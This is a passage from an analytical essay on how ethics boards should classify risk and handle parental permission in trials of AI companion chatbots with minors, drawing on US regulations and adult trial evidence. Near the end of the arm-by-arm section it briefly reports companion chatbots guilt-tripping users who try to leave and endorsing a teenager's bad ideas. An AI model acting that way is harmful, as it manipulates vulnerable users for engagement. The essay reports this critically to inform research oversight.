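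The tests in 46.405 and 46.406 apply to an "intervention or procedure", and most studies contain several. Under component analysis, which the ethicist Charles Weijer did much to develop, the board classifies each procedure separately and approves the study only if every one passes.

Suppose the researchers in the example trial offered each teenager eight free counselling sessions. The sessions might do a lot of good, but they could not justify a distressing pause in arm C, because the teenagers could have the counselling without the pause. If boards weighed a study's total benefits against its total risks, researchers could get approval for almost any risk by adding enough unrelated benefits.

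Each arm of a randomised trial also needs its own classification. Boards already do this in drug trials, where the new drug may benefit a sick child but a placebo injection will not, so the injection has to be justified under 46.404 or 46.406. In the example trial, even if removing affectionate language in arm B helped teenagers, that would not make arm C more acceptable.

The researchers assign participants to arms at random, so they cannot enrol a 13-year-old for whom arm C would be too risky, even though he might be assigned to arm A. They also have to seek parental permission under the requirements for the most demanding arm.

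Many boards probably apply the method loosely. In the 2004 survey, 60% of chairs counted added psychological counselling as a direct benefit of a study, and 10% counted payment. In the example trial, a board should treat the weekly call from research staff as a component with its own small risks and benefits, and should not count those benefits in favour of arm C.

### Whose daily life?

The argument for treating companion use as minimal risk is that the definition refers to daily life and teenagers already talk to companions, so a researcher who gives a teenager a companion adds nothing out of the ordinary.

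Survey figures only partly support the premise. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried a companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, but only 13% used one daily. Use may have grown since. Still, on these figures, trying a companion is a normal teenage experience, but about seven in eight teenagers do not talk to one every day for eight weeks.

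Even if 90% of minors used companion chatbots, research involving that use would not necessarily be minimal risk. The definition of minimal risk compares the probability and size of harms, and a common activity can be dangerous. Many teenagers ride with friends who text while driving, but no review board would let researchers arrange such rides. If popularity were enough, companies could get a hazardous product classified as minimal risk by selling it widely.

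The regulation also doesn't specify whose daily life should be the standard. The national commission that wrote the Belmont Report had referred to the daily lives of healthy children when it defined minimal risk in 1977, but the government left the word "healthy" out of the final rule. The board can therefore compare the study's risks with those in the daily life of the child who will take part (the relative reading) or with those in the daily life of an average healthy child (the uniform reading).

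The relative and uniform readings give different answers for a 15-year-old who has no close friends and spends four hours a night with a companion chatbot. Under the relative reading, researchers could ask her to spend the same amount of time with a different companion and call it minimal risk, because she already does this most evenings. Under the uniform reading, they could not classify it that way, because an average healthy 15-year-old does not spend four hours a night with a chatbot.

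The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, endorsed the uniform reading in its 2004 report *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children*. Its main reason was fairness, since the relative reading would let researchers expose some children to more risk because their lives were already more dangerous or painful.

Defenders of a 1990s study in Baltimore relied on that reasoning. Researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute had compared cheaper and more expensive ways of reducing lead paint in rented houses, and measured the lead in the blood of young children who lived there. The defenders argued that the children would otherwise have lived in houses at least as contaminated. In 2001 Maryland's highest court let two families' lawsuits go ahead and compared the research to the Tuskegee syphilis study. The state passed its own research statute the following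 year.

A board should take into account that a child with diabetes may mind a blood test less than other children do, and it can do so under the uniform reading as well as the relative one. Under the uniform reading, an average healthy child's life sets the threshold, and the board then estimates how much harm the procedure would do to the children who will actually enrol. Estimating harm to the actual participants can also make a study of companions look riskier. A two-week pause would hardly bother an average teenager, but the board has to consider how it would affect teenagers who rely on the companion every night.

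Neither reading fully deals with risks such as riding with a friend who texts while driving, since the average healthy teenager may have such a friend. In 1993, Benjamin Freedman, Abraham Fuks and Charles Weijer suggested that boards instead consider which risks a careful and informed parent would let a child take. Parents disagree about companion chatbots and few are well informed about them, so this test will not give a firm answer here, but under it a risk is not acceptable merely because it is common.

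Researchers studying children who already use a companion have a better argument, which does not depend on either reading. The definition covers harm anticipated *in the research*. If researchers observe people using a product they already chose, and do nothing to change how they use it, the product's effects are not risks of the study. This argument does not apply when researchers give a companion to a child who had none.

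### Loneliness and heavy use as "conditions"

Under 46.406, a board can approve research that poses slightly more than minimal risk and offers no benefit to the child, but only to learn about the child's own disorder or condition. Few companion chatbot users will have a relevant diagnosis, so approval will often depend on how broadly the board interprets "condition".

The Institute of Medicine's 2004 report proposed defining a condition as a specific physical, psychological, neurodevelopmental or social characteristic that harms children's health and well-being or makes later health problems more likely. An established body of scientific evidence or clinical knowledge must support the link.

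Loneliness probably meets this definition. In a 2020 review of research on children and adolescents, Maria Loades and colleagues found that loneliness was associated with mental health problems later on, up to nine years later in some studies. But most teenagers are lonely now and then, so researchers would need to set a threshold on a tested scale and show that scores above it predict later problems.

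Heavy companion use does not yet meet the definition of a condition, because nobody has established that it harms children. The research is meant to find out whether it does, so a board that called heavy use a condition would have to assume the study's conclusion to approve the study. Emotional dependence comes closer, because the term itself implies harm. But much of the evidence about it in minors comes from posts like those Namvarpour and colleagues collected, written by people who chose to describe their problems.

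Accepting loneliness as a condition would help only those studies in which every child who faces the extra risk is lonely and the findings would teach researchers something vital about loneliness. The 300 minors in the example trial qualify for it because they use a companion, and many of them will have plenty of friends. Researchers may argue that all young companion users are "at risk" of loneliness or dependence. A board that accepted this would have no reason to reject the same argument for any other group of children, since every child is at risk of something.

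### Evidence from trials with adults

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which minors chatted with a live companion chatbot. Boards therefore have to estimate the risk from trials with adults, and three randomised trials are the most useful.

In the largest trial, from 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises the results. Participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people (coefficient −0.02). Those who spent longer with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier, socialise less and show more emotional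 dependence and problematic use. These associations were also small, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.06.

Soon after newspapers reported the findings about heavy users, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues published a critique, *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. They point out that the researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so lonely people may simply have talked more. Participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Ophir and colleagues doubt that so little conversation could make anybody dependent.

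Their objection about randomisation is right, so the trial does not prove that heavy use does harm. Their objection that the researchers analysed people's final loneliness instead of the change in it is weaker. The analysis already adjusted for each person's starting score, and in a linear model with that adjustment, using change scores gives exactly the same estimated effect of chatbot use. The adjustment cannot account for events during the month, such as a breakup that makes someone both lonelier and more talkative.

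Ophir and colleagues want people to remember instead that participants became less lonely on average. That finding also has a serious weakness, because nobody in the trial went without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the trial, lists the missing comparison as something to improve and acknowledges that 28 days may be too short for a measurable change. Ophir and colleagues accept that the lack of clear evidence of harm does not show that the chatbot is safe.

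Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72, with an average age of 34, to chat with Replika or, as a comparison without AI, to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 people who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. But with about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed a modest harm or benefit.

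The groups differed on one scale, which measured desire to connect. After one week, the Replika users scored 1.95 out of 5 and the word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the items are about whether respondents want or need someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A high score could mean that Replika made people more sociable, or that it left them wanting something they were not getting.

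Two further results are mildly reassuring. Guingrich and Graziano used scores for loneliness, self-esteem, social health, neuroticism and mental health problems to identify the 31 Replika users who were more vulnerable. These users did not report a larger effect on their relationships than the other 47. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Neither result is strong evidence about people who seek out a companion chatbot, because the researchers paid participants to talk to Replika, and many may never have wanted a companion chatbot.

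The trial with participants closest in age to minors comes from the University of British Columbia (UBC). According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% among those who used the chatbot, which was no better than the journal.

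The comparison was not entirely fair to the chatbot. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the student pairs met briefly in person before they began texting. Most participants were also not very lonely to begin with, so there was little loneliness to relieve. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The thesis behind the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), presents the result only as initial evidence.

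Other research has found more benefit from companions. PsyPost reported on a study in which college students who used Replika became less lonely than students who did standard psychological support activities. In De Freitas's experiments, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. The relief returned each day over a week but did not build up. The UBC students also felt less negative right after chatting with the bot, so the two sets of results are compatible. Companions seem to improve people's mood for a while, but it is doubtful whether they reduce loneliness in the longer run.

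Some developmental researchers worry about a harm that would develop slowly. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes what Ha and colleagues call "relational displacement", in which adolescents talk to an AI instead of other people. Teenagers who avoid difficult conversations with friends, family or partners may miss the chance to learn skills that protect them against depression and loneliness. A trial of two to four weeks could not detect this, but a year-long survey might. 404 Media reports that in one such survey of more than 2,000 people, from the same laboratory as the UBC trial, people who increased their chatbot use were slightly lonelier later, and people who became lonelier went on to use chatbots slightly more. The survey was not an experiment, so other changes in people's lives could explain both findings.

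Rare but severe harm is harder still to measure. A study counts as minimal risk only if serious harm is no more likely than in ordinary life, and average loneliness scores are almost no help in judging that. A trial of 981 people with no serious incidents could only rule out rates above roughly 1 in 330, and a rate of 1 in 330 would be far too high for a risk like self-harm. A board can reasonably conclude that a few minutes of use a day for a few weeks does little to the average adult, but it has much less evidence about a 14-year-old who talks to a companion for hours.

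### Transcripts instead of a live companion

Researchers can learn something about minors without exposing them to a companion chatbot. Kim, Xie and Yang (*I am here for you*, 2025) recruited 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15 online. Each person read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot was affectionate and promised to be there for the student no matter what. In the other, it was kind but said that AI has no feelings, and gave more general advice.

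The survey took about 15 minutes. Parents consented before passing a separate link to their children, who gave assent. Reading fewer than 400 words about a group project and then answering standard questions on stress and anxiety falls well within the limits of minimal risk.

Among adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the affectionate chatbot, 14% preferred the more reserved one, and the rest liked both equally. Asked which they would want for their child, 53% of parents chose the affectionate chatbot, whose style worries many experts, and 29% chose the reserved one. Adolescents rated the affectionate chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 2.83 for the reserved one, and also found it more likeable, trustworthy and human.

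The study by Kim and colleagues is best read as leaving open whether adolescents found the reserved chatbot less helpful than the affectionate one. The affectionate chatbot scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness, a larger gap than the 0.31 points for trust, but only the difference in trust was statistically significant in their models. These results do not firmly support their conclusion that adolescents found both chatbots about equally helpful, which would suggest that companies could tone down the affection with little downside.

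Parents of the adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot rated their children's family relationships lower on average, at 46.6 compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the reserved one, on a scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10. The adolescents' own anxiety scores were higher, at 51.3 compared with 44.9. Depression scores, which also came from parents, did not differ significantly. The result for social isolation was borderline, and the paper gives two different p-values for it, 0.050 and 0.029.

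None of this shows that affectionate chatbots make teenagers anxious or dependent. The adolescents read someone else's conversation instead of having their own, and Kim and colleagues measured preference and distress at the same time. The two transcripts also differ in more than affection, since the reserved chatbot cites research and talks about "many students" in a lecturing tone that some readers may have disliked. For a board, the study is still a useful first step because it gives some idea of which teenagers a change in tone might affect most, at almost no risk to anyone.

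### The example trial, arm by arm

**Arm A**, in which minors use their companion as usual, is minimal risk. The researchers do not supply the companion, and questionnaires about mood and loneliness are routine psychological tests. This classification holds only if the study does not encourage more use. Guingrich and Graziano paid participants a weekly bonus of $5 to $10 if they did their task on at least five days. That made sense in a trial that assigned adults to a task, but in arm A it would mean the researchers were asking teenagers to use their companion. Payment should depend on completed questionnaires, whether or not the participant opened the app that week.

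Arm B, in which the companion stops declaring affection, is probably minimal risk for most minors. Companies often change how their products talk, and teenagers may find a more reserved companion a little disappointing. But Kim and colleagues studied an unfamiliar chatbot, while in arm B a companion that told a teenager last week that it loved her will stop saying so. Anxious teenagers with difficult families may feel this most. A board could reasonably ask the researchers to screen out minors with very high dependence scores.

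If the board thought that arm B carried more than minimal risk even then, the researchers would struggle to justify it. They might claim a direct benefit under 46.405 on the grounds that less affection will reduce dependence, but no trial has shown this in minors. With 100 minors in each arm, the trial could also reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and most effects in the adult trials were much smaller. The board would therefore have good reason to doubt that the study is likely to produce vital knowledge, as 46.406 requires.

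**Arm C** is the hardest to approve. A two-week pause poses minimal risk to a teenager who opens the app twice a week, for whom it is like having a phone confiscated. The risk may well be more than minimal for one who depends on the companion every night, since losing a companion can cause real distress. Section 46.405 is a poor fit because it requires a prospect of direct benefit, and nobody has shown that a pause benefits minors. Under 46.406, the researchers could argue that the pause resembles ordinary service outages, but the study would also have to concern a disorder or condition that the participants have, and using a companion is not one.

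The researchers could admit only lightly attached minors to the trial, but then arm C would show little about the more attached teenagers people worry about. They could let participants end the pause whenever they liked, which would lower the risk but make the result harder to interpret. Trying the pause on the adults first would be better. If most of them barely notice it, a board could classify a pause for minors with far more confidence.

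If the researchers instead give a companion to a 14-year-old who has never had one, to use every day for eight weeks, they create the exposure themselves and cannot argue that the companion's effects fall outside the study. The daily-life argument also fails on the uniform reading, since most teenagers do not use a companion every day and nobody knows how risky it is for those who do. Clark found chatbots that would endorse a troubled teenager's bad ideas, and De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion.

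If the 14-year-old is lonely, direct benefit is the most promising justification for the study. But 46.405 requires the balance of risk and benefit to be at least as good as that of the available alternatives, and in the UBC trial, texting another student worked better than the chatbot. The researcher would have to explain why a companion chatbot is at least as good a choice as a supervised introduction to another teenager.

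That leaves 46.406, which would apply only if loneliness counts as a condition and the board finds that eight weeks of daily use is only a minor increase over minimal risk. Without any trial in minors, the board has no sound basis for that finding. A study like this belongs under 46.407, and if the health department is not funding it, a board should probably refuse. The board could be more willing to approve a much smaller version, in which a 14-year-old talks for 20 minutes to a chatbot that cannot profess affection, with a researcher in the room. That version might well be minimal risk, and it would give later boards their first direct evidence about minors.

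## Deciding who can consent for a minor

A minor can normally join a study only if a parent or guardian permits it and the minor assents. Ethics boards can waive parental permission in some studies. Researchers who study companion chatbots have an unusual reason to request a waiver, because a parent may first learn from the permission form that their child uses one.

### One parent or both

The eCFR defines a parent as the child's biological or adoptive parent, and a guardian as someone whom state or local law authorises to consent to the child's general medical care. A stepfather who has not adopted the child, or a grandmother who is raising the child without a court order, may be neither. Both might honestly tick a box marked "parent or guardian", so an online form should ask for the exact relationship.

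HHS advises boards to generally seek permission from both parents, but a board may accept one parent's permission for minimal-risk research (46.404) and for research that may directly benefit the child (46.405). Research under 46.406 or 46.407 requires permission from both parents, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child's care and custody. A divorced mother with sole custody can therefore decide alone. A father who works abroad but answers his email probably counts as reasonably available, so his permission would still be needed.

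The regulation doesn't cover parents who disagree about a minimal-risk study. Suppose a mother permits her son to join the example trial after his father has banned the companion at the father's house. Her permission is legally enough if the board has decided to accept permission from one parent. But the son has to live with his parents' disagreement, and if his father takes the phone away every other weekend, that also compromises the data. Researchers should ask the parent who signs whether another parent objects.

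If a board placed arm C under 46.406, it would have to require both parents' permission for all 300 minors, including the 200 who would never undergo the pause, because the arm with the strictest requirement determines what applies to everyone.

HHS generally expects researchers to approach the parents before the child, but it accepts the reverse order in some minimal-risk research. Its example is a school study of how children respond to music, in which interested pupils take a form home. In a companion study, asking the teenager first lets one who is hiding the companion decline before anyone contacts a parent.

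### Children in state care

Section 46.409 sets extra conditions for wards, meaning children in the legal care of the state or another agency or institution. The conditions apply only to research under 46.406 or 46.407. Such research must either concern the children's status as wards or take place in a school, camp, hospital, institution or similar setting where most participants are not wards.

The board must also require that each ward have an advocate in addition to the guardian. The advocate needs suitable experience and must agree to act in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part. One advocate may serve several children, but must have no other connection with the research, the investigators or the guardian organisation. HHS suggests a board member, someone from an ombudsman's office or a case worker. A case worker employed by the agency that has custody would not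 qualify, because that agency is the guardian organisation.

In 2005 the Associated Press reported that foster children in several American states had entered HIV drug trials, often without the advocates the researchers had promised.

In the example trial, arms A and B are probably minimal risk, so a foster child could join without an advocate. Permission would have to come from whoever holds legal authority, which is often an agency or a court rather than the foster parents. A board could reasonably ask for an advocate anyway, because the official who signs the form may not know how the child is sleeping. If arm C fell under 46.406, the researchers would probably have to exclude wards, since it is hard to argue that an online trial takes place in a setting similar to a school or camp.

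### Participants who turn 18

Parental permission is no longer enough once a participant reaches the legal age of consent, which is 18 in most states. HHS does not treat the earlier permission and assent as equivalent to an adult's informed consent. If researchers are still questioning the participant, or analysing data they can link to that person, they must obtain the participant's own consent unless the review board waives it.

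Some minors will turn 18 even during a short study. If the ages of the 300 minors in the example trial are evenly spread, about 60 are 17 at the start, and about nine of those will turn 18 within eight weeks. The researchers should record birthdays at enrolment and have an adult consent form ready. If a participant doesn't return the form, the researchers should stop collecting data from that person. They should also stop sending updates to the parents unless the participant agrees.

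### Three ways to take part without a parent

Local law sometimes allows minors to consent to the procedure under study. HHS gives treatment for sexually transmitted infections and pregnancy as examples. The federal regulation defines children as people below the legal age for consent to the treatments or procedures involved in the research, under the law where the research takes place. If a state lets 15-year-olds consent to treatment for an infection, and a study involves only that treatment, those 15-year-olds are not children under subpart D and give informed consent as adults do. If the researchers add a procedure that the state law doesn't cover, the participants count as children again.

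Talking to a companion chatbot doesn't fit this definition well, because laws on minors' consent mostly concern health care and a companion is a consumer product. The fact that no consent law stops a 15-year-old from chatting doesn't make her old enough to consent under the definition. The same reasoning would apply to surveys and interviews, which would leave the special rules for surveying children with almost nothing to cover. A company's minimum age of 13 doesn't make her old enough either, because terms of service do not set the legal age of consent. A chatbot that a clinic offers as mental health treatment might fit the definition where teenagers can consent to such treatment, but the FDA's device rules might then apply.

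Under the general waiver in 46.116(f), a board can dispense with consent in minimal-risk research, and it can dispense with parental permission on the same terms. The board must find that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use it in a form that does not identify people;
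- the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The University of California San Diego's board granted such a waiver for a survey of young people in *Evaluation of 24-Month Effects of the Close to Home Program*, a study of a program to prevent sexual and dating violence. Participants under 18 still gave their own assent by electronic signature.

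Most companion studies will have trouble showing that they could not "practicably" be done without waiving parental permission. Researchers who email a teenager every week can also email a parent. The chance that some parents will refuse does not make asking impracticable. If it did, boards could waive permission whenever parents were likely to object. Researchers have a better argument if they can show that asking would distort the sample so badly that the study could not answer its question.

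The remaining route, 46.408(c), allows a waiver for populations in which parental permission "is not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects", such as neglected or abused children. Researchers must substitute another suitable protection, and the waiver must not conflict with federal, state or local law. The provision is not limited to minimal-risk research, although the risk helps determine which substitute is adequate. HHS suggests a child advocate or an assent monitor, who checks how researchers obtain the child's agreement.

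*Co-design of a digital health intervention* describes a Kenyan project that offers examples of other possible substitutes for parental consent. The researchers obtained a waiver under Kenya's guidelines for 15- to 17-year-olds in a study of contraceptive advice, because asking parents could have exposed the teenagers' sexual activity. They trained staff to protect participants' privacy and encouraged each minor to consult a trusted adult before joining.

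Minors who use companion chatbots are not, as a group, the kind of population 46.408(c) describes, because most presumably have parents who can protect them. Some smaller groups may be, such as teenagers who talk to a companion about a sexuality they hide from hostile parents, or who turned to it because of abuse at home. If the companion counts as a medical device, the 46.408(c) waiver may be unavailable even for these groups. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) covers minimal-risk clinical investigations, but the agency's regulations on children have no equivalent of 46.408(c).

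### Oregon's four conditions

Oregon law does not address minors' consent to research. The ethics board of the state's public health division therefore borrows from the law on medical care, which lets people consent to most procedures at 15. Under Oregon Public Health Division's *Children Participation in Research* (2026), a policy revised in May, the board may let minors consent for themselves from age 15, or 14 for research related to mental health care, on four conditions:

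1. The research may directly benefit the minor.
2. Its procedures do not differ substantially in risk or benefit from existing treatment to which the minor could legally consent.
3. Parental consent is not in the minor's best interest, or is extremely difficult or impossible to obtain.
4. The research otherwise meets the federal requirements for research with children.

The Oregon policy is stricter than the federal definition of a child. Under the federal definition, a 15-year-old who can legally consent to a procedure can consent to a study of it without involving her parents. The Oregon policy also requires that the study offer a possible benefit and that there be a good reason for not asking them.

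The example trial fails the first two conditions. Arms B and C have no proven benefit for minors, and neither corresponds to a treatment a 15-year-old could request from a doctor. Calling the trial mental health research would not fix this, since it would only lower the age to 14.

### A tick-box in Australia and Canada

*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of people who used JEM, a chatbot that gives information and short exercises on body image. JEM follows prewritten scripts and is not a companion. The surveys were optional and anonymous, and 230 people aged 13 to 64 completed the main one.

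Monash University's ethics committee let users aged 16 and 17 consent for themselves. Users aged 13 to 15 had to confirm online that they had obtained a parent's or guardian's consent. The committee considered this proportionate because the surveys were anonymous and low-risk. *Adolescents' Perspectives on Self‐Regulation and Need for Change in Digital Media Use*, a focus-group study by Todorovic, Bogaerts and Larsen that an Amsterdam board approved, also used 16 as the dividing line, but parents of younger participants gave active consent.

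With the JEM procedure, the only evidence that a parent agreed is the child's statement. More than half of the respondents used JEM because they thought they might have an eating disorder, and about one in twelve was not ready to speak to a real person. A 13-year-old in that position might well tick the box without asking anyone. But Sharp and colleagues could not have checked without collecting names, and a record linking a named child to a suspected eating disorder could do more harm than the survey.

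An American board could approve something similar for a minimal-risk survey. Under 46.117, it can waive the parent's signature while still requiring the parent's permission. But if it expects many children to tick the box untruthfully, it is in effect waiving permission too, and should decide whether the study meets the conditions for that.

### The Mental Health America trials

Mental Health America is a nonprofit that offers free screening questionnaires online. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* (Romanelli, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a series of trials with the site's LGBTQ visitors. Most visitors leave the site after seeing their screening results, and the trials test whether short messages persuade more of them to read on.

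The trials include people aged 14 and over in the United States who complete a depression questionnaire and identify as LGBTQ in an optional survey. The site randomly shows each participant one of four kinds of message, or none, on the results page. It randomises again if the participant opens one of the recommended pages. All the usual content stays available whichever message appears.

The University of Washington's board approved the protocol in December 2025. It waived consent for participants of every age, so nobody learns on the site that the messages are part of an experiment. It also waived parental permission for those aged 14 to 17 under 46.408(c). By 13 April 2026, a month after enrolment began, 2,004 of the 3,878 participants were in that age group.

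Romanelli and colleagues give several reasons for waiving parental permission. Conflict and poor communication with parents are often the main barriers to mental health care for LGBTQ adolescents. Asking parents for permission could endanger adolescents who have not told them about their sexuality or gender identity. Formal consent would also change how people behave on the site. The team set the minimum age at 14, based on research into adolescents' health literacy and decision-making.

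The first two reasons are strong. A parent who received a form for this study would learn that the child was LGBTQ and had been screened for depression, so asking permission might well be riskier than taking part. The concern about natural behaviour is more relevant to the general waiver, since it does not show that parents would fail to protect their children.

The substitute protection is weaker. Romanelli and colleagues describe crisis lines and an automatic message for anyone whose answers suggest a risk of suicide, but the site gives these to every visitor. They do not describe an advocate or an assent monitor. That may be enough for an experiment that consists of a sentence on a web page, but it would not be enough for eight weeks with an altered companion chatbot.

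The waiver depends on keeping participants' identities secret, but the protocol overstates how well they are protected. Mental Health America converts visitors' internet addresses with a function called MD5 before the researchers receive them, and the protocol describes the result as impossible to reverse. However, the older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can convert them all and look for a match unless the conversion also uses a secret value.

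### Gillick, and boards that disagree

In Britain, the starting point is a 1985 case about contraception. Victoria Gillick, a mother, challenged government guidance that allowed doctors to advise girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords ruled against her by three to two. Under the resulting Gillick test, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they have enough maturity and understanding to grasp fully what it involves.

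The Gillick test is about treatment, and British authorities have been cautious about extending it to research. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) reports that the central office for British research ethics committees saw a profound difference between receiving medical care and joining a study. The office regarded parental consent for research as an ethical requirement, even if not a legal one. The Health Research Authority, which now oversees the field, notes that Gillick is commonly assumed to apply to research other than drug trials. For drug trials, the law requires a parent or legal representative to consent for anyone under 16.

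Ruiz-Canela and colleagues find this distinction hard to defend in some cases. A 16-year-old can legally have sex, but might need a parent's consent to answer an anonymous questionnaire about it. They would let boards waive parental permission when the risk is minimal and the questions concern something the law already lets adolescents decide. Their argument covers observational studies, so it could support a survey of companion users but not arms B and C.

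A Gillick assessment also covers only one child and one decision, which makes it laborious in a trial with 300 minors. Some researchers have used a short test instead. *Missing assent*, a review of HIV research with young men who have sex with men, lists a 2020 online study by Nelson and colleagues. Adolescents aged 14 to 17 had up to three attempts to answer four questions about the study's procedures, risks and benefits, and were ineligible if they could not answer all four correctly. Such a test checks only whether minors understand the study information, which is one part of their capacity to consent.

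Ethics boards can disagree about parental consent even when reviewing the same study. *Family-Based Discrimination, Non-disclosure of Sexual Orientation or Gender identity* describes a Brazilian project on HIV prevention for adolescents in three cities. The board in São Paulo waived parental consent for all participants. The board in Salvador waived it only for adolescents in vulnerable situations or with broken family ties, and the board in Belo Horizonte refused a collective waiver. A companion chatbot trial with sites in several countries could easily run into the same problem.

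### What parents notice

The main argument for requiring parental permission is that waiving it removes the adult most likely to notice harm. Staff in an online trial might speak to a teenager once a week. A parent is much more likely to notice that she has stopped sleeping, eating with the family or going to school.

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what that adult would notice. It compares 1,489 posts about young people's companion use from teenagers' Reddit communities with 139 from parents' communities. Parents raised sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of their posts, and teenagers in 6%. The two groups mentioned attachment and dependence about equally often, at 16% and 19%. Teenagers described emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, but parents did so in only 5%.

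Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice visible signs, such as long hours at night or explicit messages in a chat they read. They are less likely to notice a conversation about a fight with a friend, because it looks like any other. These figures call for caution because the parents and teenagers came from different families and people tend to post when something has gone wrong. Still, they suggest that parents could help to spot compulsive use but might misjudge how much a child would miss the companion's support. A permission form for arm B or C should explain that possibility.

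### What asking can cost

Asking a parent for permission can harm a teenager before the study begins. A parent who learns of the companion from a permission form may ban it, and restriction was the most common response in the posts by parents, at 39%. The teenager would then lose the companion suddenly and indefinitely without having enrolled, which is harsher than arm C. Researchers could avoid this by describing the trial as a study of "technology use", but then the parent would not know what she was permitting.

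The risk is greater if the form, or the argument that follows, reveals a child's sexuality. Berkane and colleagues describe a teenager who began to question their orientation after a sexual roleplay with a chatbot. *Real-Time Exposure to Intersectional Minority Stressors and Alcohol Use* cites research showing that young people can suffer psychological or physical harm when they come out to their parents, and that many sexual minority youth decline studies that require parental consent.

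Refusals of this kind also bias the sample. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite a school depression-screening study in which fewer students took part when parents had to give active permission, and students at high risk were especially likely to drop out of the sample. The same could easily happen in a companion trial. In Kim and colleagues' transcript study, adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot had poorer family relationships on average. If mostly open, harmonious families return the form, the example trial will underestimate how much the loss of affectionate language matters to adolescents from other families.

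Ruiz-Canela and colleagues also cite a finding that 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds would report suicidal thoughts if researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% would if researchers said they would share information with parents. This supports confidentiality more than it supports waiving parental consent, because a parent can permit a study while agreeing not to read her child's answers, with stated exceptions for danger.

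Opt-out consent is a possible compromise. Researchers inform the parents and enrol the child unless a parent objects. This still reveals the child's use of a companion chatbot, so it does little for a teenager who is hiding it. It also requires a waiver under the American rules, which define permission as a parent's agreement, because a parent who doesn't respond hasn't agreed.

On balance, parental permission seems right for experiments that change a companion, because an observant adult at home can help protect the child. For a one-time anonymous survey, a parent has little to protect the child from, and the bias introduced by requiring permission may ruin the result. Researchers who want a waiver should show which teenagers would be harmed or lost to the study if permission were required, and who would look after them in a parent's place. They should not rely on the general claim that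 teenagers value privacy.

### Permission to use a product

Children and Screens, a nonprofit concerned with digital media and child development, asked its Evidence Council whether minors should need parental permission to use AI companion platforms. The council voted 7–2 in favour of requiring it for everyone under 18. The majority cited emotional reliance, sexual content, dangerous advice, lost sleep and inconsistent safeguards. Several members also thought a permission requirement would start useful conversations between parents and children.

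The two dissenters feared that a blanket rule would encourage secret use and harm marginalised young people who need somewhere private to explore sensitive subjects. They preferred graduated access and strong default safeguards, particularly for older adolescents. Members on both sides agreed that parental permission alone would not solve the problem. The voters were nine members of the organisation's own advisory board, though the announcement presents the vote as the view of a strong majority of leading experts.

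A board should not treat this vote as settling who must agree to research. Permission to use a product covers whether a child should have it at all, while permission for research covers what the researchers add, such as random assignment, questionnaires and changes to the companion, mostly for other people's benefit. A mother who lets her son use a companion has not agreed that researchers may alter it. A parent who signs the research form does not necessarily approve of the companion either, since some will sign hoping their child is assigned to arm C.

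Refusing permission for the product also has different consequences from refusing permission for an observational study. If a parent refuses permission for the product, the child is supposed to stop using it. If the parent refuses permission for the study, the child can keep using the product with nobody watching for harm. The majority's worries about the product are therefore a weak reason to keep a teenager out of a survey, though they are a good reason to involve parents when researchers supply a companion. A research waiver does not remove any legal requirement for a parent's permission to use the product.

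### Checking ages and parents online

Researchers who recruit online have to establish that the teenager's stated age is correct, that the person giving permission is an adult, and that this adult has authority over the teenager. Most available tools deal with the first two.

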